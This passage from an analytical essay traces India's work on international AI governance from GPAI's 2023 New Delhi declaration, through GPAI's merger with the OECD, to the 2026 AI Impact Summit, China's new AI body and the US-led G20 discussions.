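The New Delhi declaration also drops the ministers' statement in Tokyo that they "oppose unlawful and irresponsible use" of AI that was out of line with their shared values, which sounded like a rebuke to authoritarian governments. The 2023 text keeps several references to democratic values and human rights, but it drops a specific mention of trade unions as partners.

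The declaration's most important omission concerns money. In Tokyo, the ministers had invited members to help finance GPAI, including its secretariat and a proposed pooled fund for projects. In New Delhi a year later, they listed more things to support but did not ask for funds. They promised to sustain GPAI's projects by adopting relevant ones, in line with each country's priorities. GPAI was still raising money. Paic said in October that a new mechanism would let all members contribute to projects that France and Canada had mostly paid for until then. But the declaration does not link that money to computing power or data for poorer countries.

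### Speaking for the Global South

India had promised from the start to use its position as chair to help developing countries. In November 2022, Singh said India would ensure that their concerns were "put on par with those of developed countries", according to the Indian magazine Swarajya. At the summit, Modi argued that people in the Global South would accept AI more readily if they saw that they had a crucial role in developing it.

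The declaration does not use the phrase "Global South", but Chandrasekhar used it repeatedly when presenting the text. He told reporters that GPAI would focus on including countries from the Global South and on making AI platforms and solutions available to their people. His claim about inclusion reasonably paraphrases paragraph 14, in which ministers promised to pursue a diverse membership "with a particular focus on low and middle-income countries". The ministers did not go as far as promising to make AI platforms and solutions available to people in those countries.

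The two terms also cover different countries. Serbia, for example, is a middle-income country that few people would place in the Global South. The summit's organisers used "Global South" freely when describing sessions on farming and climate, so the term's absence from the negotiated text may well reflect what other members would accept. GPAI has not published the drafts that could settle the question.

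Jain also reported that a task force or smaller group of members would spend the following months drafting principles and guardrails for AI, perhaps for discussion at a mid-term meeting. The declaration contains no such plan. Ministers may have agreed on it orally, but readers who relied on press reports would have thought members had committed to more than they put in writing.

GPAI's membership was a more basic problem for India's claim. According to the two organizations' membership lists, 22 of GPAI's 28 countries belonged to the OECD in 2023. The other six were Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. Serbia is in Europe and Singapore is one of the world's richest countries, which leaves four that fit the usual idea of the Global South.

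Sharma and Ramann (2023), in *AI for All, Beyond the Global North*, also counted four Global South members but did not name them. Carnegie India, a New Delhi research centre, published the article two weeks before the summit. Including Mexico, an OECD member that many people consider part of the Global South, would make five. On any of these counts, Senegal was the only African member. India could argue for developing countries at GPAI, but almost none of them were members.

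India's defenders can reply that the declaration was meant to change this. Bhatia had listed wider membership among India's aims in October, and GPAI already reserved one seat on its steering committee for an emerging or developing country. Jain reported that Senegal had joined that committee. Outsiders also took part in the summit, including Neema Lugangira, a Tanzanian member of parliament, who gave a keynote in a session on the global AI divide. The mailing-list contributor who linked to the declaration thanked India for bringing Global South countries into the conversation.

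Later membership figures give this defence little support. GPAI now has 46 member countries, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. Eighteen have joined since 2023. Sixteen of these are OECD members that came in with the merger, including Colombia and Costa Rica, so GPAI did gain some Latin American members. The other two, Malta and Saudi Arabia, are high-income countries. No low- or middle-income country from outside the OECD has joined since the ministers promised to focus on recruiting them. Applicants must adhere to the OECD Recommendation on AI, get the consent of every existing member and pay €20,000 a year. The fee is small for a government, but a country must also show that it can nominate qualified experts, which may be harder for the poorest.

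Indian commentators were divided about the summit. Bhatia called it a "major step" towards international cooperation on AI, but noted that GPAI excludes China. Sharma and Ramann had been more doubtful beforehand. They saw an opportunity for India to offer developing countries an alternative to American, European and Chinese approaches, but pointed out that India had limited AI infrastructure and had not yet taken a clear position on governance. They argued that India needed to define its own approach before helping to write common rules.

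Indian rights groups seem to have paid little attention to the 2023 declaration. Campaigners took more interest in the much larger AI Impact Summit of 2026. Amnesty International criticised that summit for failing to secure concrete commitments against harmful uses of AI, according to JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026). Amnesty's objection that voluntary pledges cannot replace enforceable rules applies equally to the GPAI text.

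Researchers still found India's own AI policy unclear after the summit. Since 2022, the government had alternated between leaving AI alone and intervening more directly, which caused some confusion, according to Carnegie Endowment (2024). In April 2023 it told Parliament that it was not considering a law to regulate AI's growth. Modi's call eight months later for a global framework did not strictly contradict this, since countries could agree on voluntary rules. But India had no domestic model for testing frontier systems to offer the other members.

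## 2024 to 2026: GPAI's merger with the OECD and India's later positions

In December 2023, ministers promised to strengthen GPAI's "independent and unique identity". The agreement under which the OECD hosted GPAI's secretariat was due to expire that month, and members had spent the year trying to negotiate a replacement without success. By July 2024 they had agreed to merge GPAI with the OECD's own work on AI, and India, by then Lead Chair, hosted the meeting where they announced the merger.

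### From hosting agreement to merger

GPAI's staff had always worked at the OECD, under a memorandum of understanding between Canada, France and the OECD. When talks on a new memorandum "did not conclude successfully", members supported a six-month extension to 30 June 2024, according to GPAI's (2024) concept note to its ministers on the merger.

At the New Delhi summit, members also welcomed a proposal from "the Chair" for a small working group on GPAI's future. The note does not name the Chair's country. Japan was still Lead Chair, but India was hosting and about to take over, so either could have made the proposal.

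Eighteen members joined the group initially, and it met five times between January and May 2024. On 7 March it offered GPAI's council two options:

- Keep the existing governance structure, but with a secretariat outside the OECD.
- Create a joint body with the OECD that would keep the GPAI name.

The council chose the joint body the same day. A separate secretariat would have left GPAI more independent, but members would have had to find a new host, and presumably new money, in less than four months.

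Working out the details took until 26 June. One member, not named in the note, asked for clearer wording on equal standing and control of the budget. The council then gave ministers until 28 June to comment in writing, with silence counting as approval. By the time ministers met in New Delhi on 3 July, that deadline had passed and the old hosting arrangement had expired.

In their July declaration, the ministers "recognise" the 2023 declaration, in which they had stated their dedication to GPAI's independence, but they "reaffirm" only the commitment to a diverse membership. They do not mention collaborative AI, computing power or agriculture, although India had brought these subjects to GPAI and now led the partnership.

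The note, the declaration and Firstpost's *US, France, Canada, UK, Korea, and others back India's bid* (2024) do not state which option India preferred. Unnamed government insiders told Firstpost that India wanted to bring OECD countries into GPAI, make it the leading authority on AI and expand it to 65 countries by February 2025. Those aims fit the joint body better than a separate secretariat. But Firstpost published their account almost four months after the council's choice, when Indian officials had good reason to present the outcome as their own plan. Its headline also called GPAI a prospective "global AI regulator", although neither GPAI nor the OECD has the power to regulate.

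### Why GPAI struggled on its own

The concept note does not explain why the hosting talks failed. Brookings attributes GPAI's difficulties to its structure, budget and mission. Canada and France had set up centres in Montreal and Paris to run the experts' working groups, so other members saw the two founders as in control and felt little ownership of the work.

The same structure made fundraising harder, because governments find it nearly impossible to give money to another government's centre. GPAI had also attracted members by suggesting that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind. The resulting uncertainty led to frequent staff turnover. Brookings estimates that a new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years.

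Disagreement over whether experts should help make policy left GPAI with few useful results. The OECD's own expert network helped produce a definition of AI, a scheme for classifying AI systems and a project to track AI incidents, so experts who wanted practical results had reason to work with the OECD instead.

This convincingly explains why a merger appealed to members, but not why the talks broke down. Brookings is less convincing on inclusion. It argues that the merged body is diverse enough to escape criticism, citing the 53 countries that support the G7's AI guidelines, but two of those countries, Kenya and Nigeria, don't belong to GPAI.

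### Equal standing and its limits

The merger brought together the OECD's 38 members and the six GPAI countries outside the OECD, including India. The concept note promises "no distinctions or disparities between members" in any part of the partnership's operation, including decisions on its work and on new members. Officials were also arranging for citizens of all 44 countries to be eligible for secretariat jobs.

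India therefore gained an equal say in AI work at an organisation it does not belong to. The merged body can contribute to the OECD's recommendations on AI policy, which governments had not allowed the old GPAI to do. Membership also became cheaper for countries outside the OECD. They pay €20,000 a year, and the note gives the previous contribution as €54,000.

The merger gave OECD members greater weight in GPAI. Countries outside the OECD went from being six of its 28 national members to six of 44. GPAI also follows the OECD's rules of procedure. Its members approve its budget, but that budget is part of the overall OECD budget, on which India has no vote.

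A two-thirds majority could override an objection in the old GPAI, while the new body decides by consensus. This lets India block a decision it dislikes on its own, but every other member can do the same. That is a disadvantage for India because it wanted other governments to open up their resources, which required their agreement.

Members also admit new countries by consensus. When the OECD (2024) announced the merger, it said the partnership aimed to welcome developing and emerging economies committed to its Recommendation on AI. To join, these countries have to accept principles that OECD governments wrote. Members can also invite other countries to attend as non-voting observers.

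GPAI has 46 member countries, still well short of the 65 in Firstpost's report. Its ministers meet as a council, while a plenary of all members meets twice a year and approves the work programme. More than 500 experts contribute, according to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*. The centres in Paris, Montreal and Tokyo remained open after the merger. They can also run projects outside the official programme under a related brand, but must fund those projects from other sources.

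### Collaborative AI and the IndiaAI Mission

India's year as Lead Chair was the best opportunity to turn collaborative AI into projects. The July 2024 meeting took place alongside the Global IndiaAI Summit, a public event that the government organised largely around its domestic AI programme. One of the summit's twelve sessions dealt with collaborative AI.

The panel included representatives of Nvidia, AMD, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, all major suppliers of the computing power that poorer countries lack. GPAI's record of the session shows no offer from any of them to share it. Jaya Jagdish of AMD said government support should help smaller companies obtain computing power. Rudra Chaudhuri, the director of Carnegie India, called for more tangible results and described a Nigerian diplomat who wanted to know what AI would do for Nigeria in practice. The organisers listed the session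 among the summit's outcomes as an effort to "identify mechanisms to overcome the global AI divide", but the list does not include any such mechanism.

By February 2026, GPAI's main projects included live data on countries' computing capacity, a policy toolkit for use beyond its membership, and a study of AI in agriculture and other sectors. The focus on agriculture carried over from the 2023 declaration. None of the listed projects would pool computing power or datasets, and the computing project measures capacity but does not provide access to it. The closest thing to a shared resource was the OECD's online catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, for which GPAI planned to seek more open-source contributions.

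In March 2024 the Indian government approved the IndiaAI Mission, with a budget of $1.25 billion and seven parts, including computing, datasets and Indian foundation models. At the July summit, Sunil Gupta, the head of the data-centre company Yotta, explained the need for the mission by saying that graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which developers train and run AI, were scarce and expensive in India. He said most funded start-ups could afford $2.50 an hour, but students, researchers and newer companies might need subsidies.

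In February 2026 Modi said that the mission had made 38,000 GPUs available and would add 24,000 within six months, according to PMIndia's *PM's remarks in Leaders' Plenary Session during the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He also described AIKosh, a national platform for datasets and AI models.

| | Collaborative AI at GPAI | IndiaAI Mission |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Support in principle for wider access, then a project to measure capacity | 38,000 GPUs by February 2026, at low rates |
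| Datasets | Support in principle for wider access | More than 7,500 datasets on AIKosh, along with 270 models |
| Money | No dedicated fund in either New Delhi declaration | $1.25 billion |
| Intended users | GPAI members | Chiefly Indian start-ups, researchers and developers |

The domestic programme shows that a government can widen access to computing when it is willing to pay. The international version stalled partly because Indian ministers can justify subsidies for Indian companies to their voters much more easily than subsidies for companies in Senegal, and every other GPAI government faces the same problem.

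Vaishnaw had presented collaborative AI as an extension of India's usual model of digital public infrastructure, but some Indians doubted that this model would be enough for AI. Sharad Sharma, a co-founder of the Indian technology think tank iSPIRT, told the July summit that digital public infrastructure alone could not give India strategic autonomy in AI. He warned that without more early-stage industrial research, the country risked becoming "a digital colony".

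### The AI Impact Summit of February 2026

India returned to the theme of access at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, a much larger meeting. About 118 countries took part, according to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) reported that 86 countries and two international organisations were the first to endorse the summit's declaration. Bhavsar (2026), in *AI Impact Summit 2026*, made the common mistake of counting all 88 as countries.

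Sri Lanka and Tanzania, which do not belong to GPAI, were among the endorsers. The summit supported India's claim that it could bring developing countries into the discussion far better than GPAI ever had, although a country can endorse a text without accepting India as its spokesman.

The declaration has seven themes, which the organisers called "chakras". One, "democratising AI resources", returns to the concern about access in GPAI's 2023 text. It comes with a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a voluntary framework for making basic AI resources more affordable. The endorsing countries only took note of the charter, according to News On AIR (2026). In 2023, G20 leaders had also only taken note of India's One Future Alliance, a proposal to fund digital infrastructure in poorer countries.

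Two other initiatives are more practical. The Global AI Impact Commons is a platform for copying successful uses of AI between countries, and the Trusted AI Commons is a collection of technical tools, benchmarks and good practices. Both go further than anything ministers attached to collaborative AI in 2023. But they share knowledge and software, which cost little to copy, while only a non-binding charter addresses the shortage of computing power. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* likewise describes the declaration's principles as voluntary.

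The emphasis also changed. GPAI's ministers had based cooperation on shared democratic values, whereas *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, a page on the Indian government information portal Vikaspedia, highlights respect for national sovereignty. China, which was to endorse the declaration, could more easily accept a text based on sovereignty than one based on democracy.

Modi suggested to the leaders that AI training should respect "data sovereignty" and rest on a trusted global data framework. He also suggested that companies replace the "black box" with a "glass box", in which outsiders can see and verify their safety rules, and that human values guide AI. He illustrated the last point with the thought experiment about a machine that uses up the world's resources because its only goal is to make paper clips.

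He had also called for human-centred AI and a fair place for the Global South in 2023. This time, the official account of his remarks doesn't mention the protocols for testing frontier systems or the deadline for a global agreement that he had requested at the GPAI summit, nor does it refer to either of the 2023 meetings. His emphasis on data sovereignty is also in some tension with the earlier hope of pooling datasets. A country can share data while keeping control of it, but a government that prefers not to share can now cite sovereignty as another reason to refuse.

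Ministers from Singapore and South Korea chaired GPAI's council meeting the day after the declaration. Those present praised the partnership "forged at the GPAI New Delhi Summit in July 2024" and credited a later declaration, adopted in Belgrade, with guiding the group's work. GPAI's summary does not mention the December 2023 declaration.

### Geneva, Shanghai and San Francisco

In July 2026 the United Nations held the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Kirti Vardhan Singh, India's junior foreign minister, told delegates that the Global South had to close "glaring capacity gaps" before it could take a meaningful part in governing AI. India had argued for access in 2023, and Singh extended that argument to influence over the rules.

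Singh also said that such a dialogue had to take place at the UN, which he called the foremost platform for global consensus, according to IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026). He cited the AI Impact Summit and India's domestic policies as his precedents. In 2023 an Indian official had hoped that GPAI would become AI's equivalent of the World Health Organization. The two positions are compatible, since a technical body could work alongside a UN forum, but IANS's account of the speech does not mention GPAI.

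Nine days later, representatives of 29 countries met in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organisation, an intergovernmental body that China had proposed the year before. The founders included ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). GPAI, by comparison, has one African member. Brazil and Serbia, which belong to GPAI, also signed. Membership had reached 38 by mid-August, according to ChinaTechNews's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026).

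Xi Jinping presented the organisation as China's answer to "the call of the Global South", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). This directly challenged India's diplomatic role. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the launch and called the body a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi had announced in 2023. China could therefore also claim some sympathy from the UN, which Singh had just praised.

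India did not sign. The Week's opinion article *The geopolitics of AI* (2026) suggests security concerns and India's international alignments as possible reasons, but this is conjecture. The article also warns that staying out could leave India isolated as other countries set the rules. But joining would have meant accepting a Chinese-led body headquartered in Shanghai, which would have been hard to reconcile with any Indian claim to lead.

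On 15 November India signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. All ten countries belong to Pax Silica, an American-led group concerned with AI supply chains. They promised to protect sensitive technologies from theft and illicit transfer, and to guard ports, energy networks and data systems against hostile control. They also proposed five working groups, including one on adopting AI across the economy, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026).

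The signatories mentioned "mutually beneficial access" to new technology, which recalls India's language in 2023, but they meant access among trusted partners. India is the only one of the ten that is not a high-income country. Indian ministers had asked in New Delhi in 2023 how algorithms and computing power could reach more countries, while the main concern in San Francisco was keeping such technology from those the signatories did not trust. India can pursue both aims, though it will have to explain to other developing countries whether they count as trusted partners.

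The State Department presented the new declaration as a development of Pax Silica's own principles and did not credit the 2023 meetings in the published report. It is uncertain whether the group will last. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean notes that critics consider the group non-binding, unfocused and too centred on the United States, though he is more hopeful.

### The G20 under the United States

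The newest element of the G20's 2023 text was its promise of "further discussions on international governance for AI". That promise came under pressure when the United States took over the G20 presidency. Before a ministerial meeting in North Carolina in September 2026, a White House official said that the United States would urge members not to create new institutions for governing AI, according to *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026). Canada signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation and public safety.

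All the members present, including India, then agreed on the "Carolina principles" for emerging technologies. Under these principles, governments should fund basic research, help turn discoveries into products and encourage people to adopt them. They should apply existing rules for each sector where they can, and write new ones only for problems that those rules don't cover. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, gave delivery drones as an example, because aviation law was not designed for them.

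The principles extend the "pro-innovation" approach that leaders endorsed in New Delhi, but they address what each government should do at home. IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) reports no commitment to international governance of AI or to sharing AI's benefits with poorer countries, and it does not mention the 2023 declaration. It also reports no formal ban on new institutions, so Washington may not have obtained everything it wanted.

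After the ministers' text, G20 leaders could still restore the New Delhi language on governance or leave it out. They meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, according to Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026).
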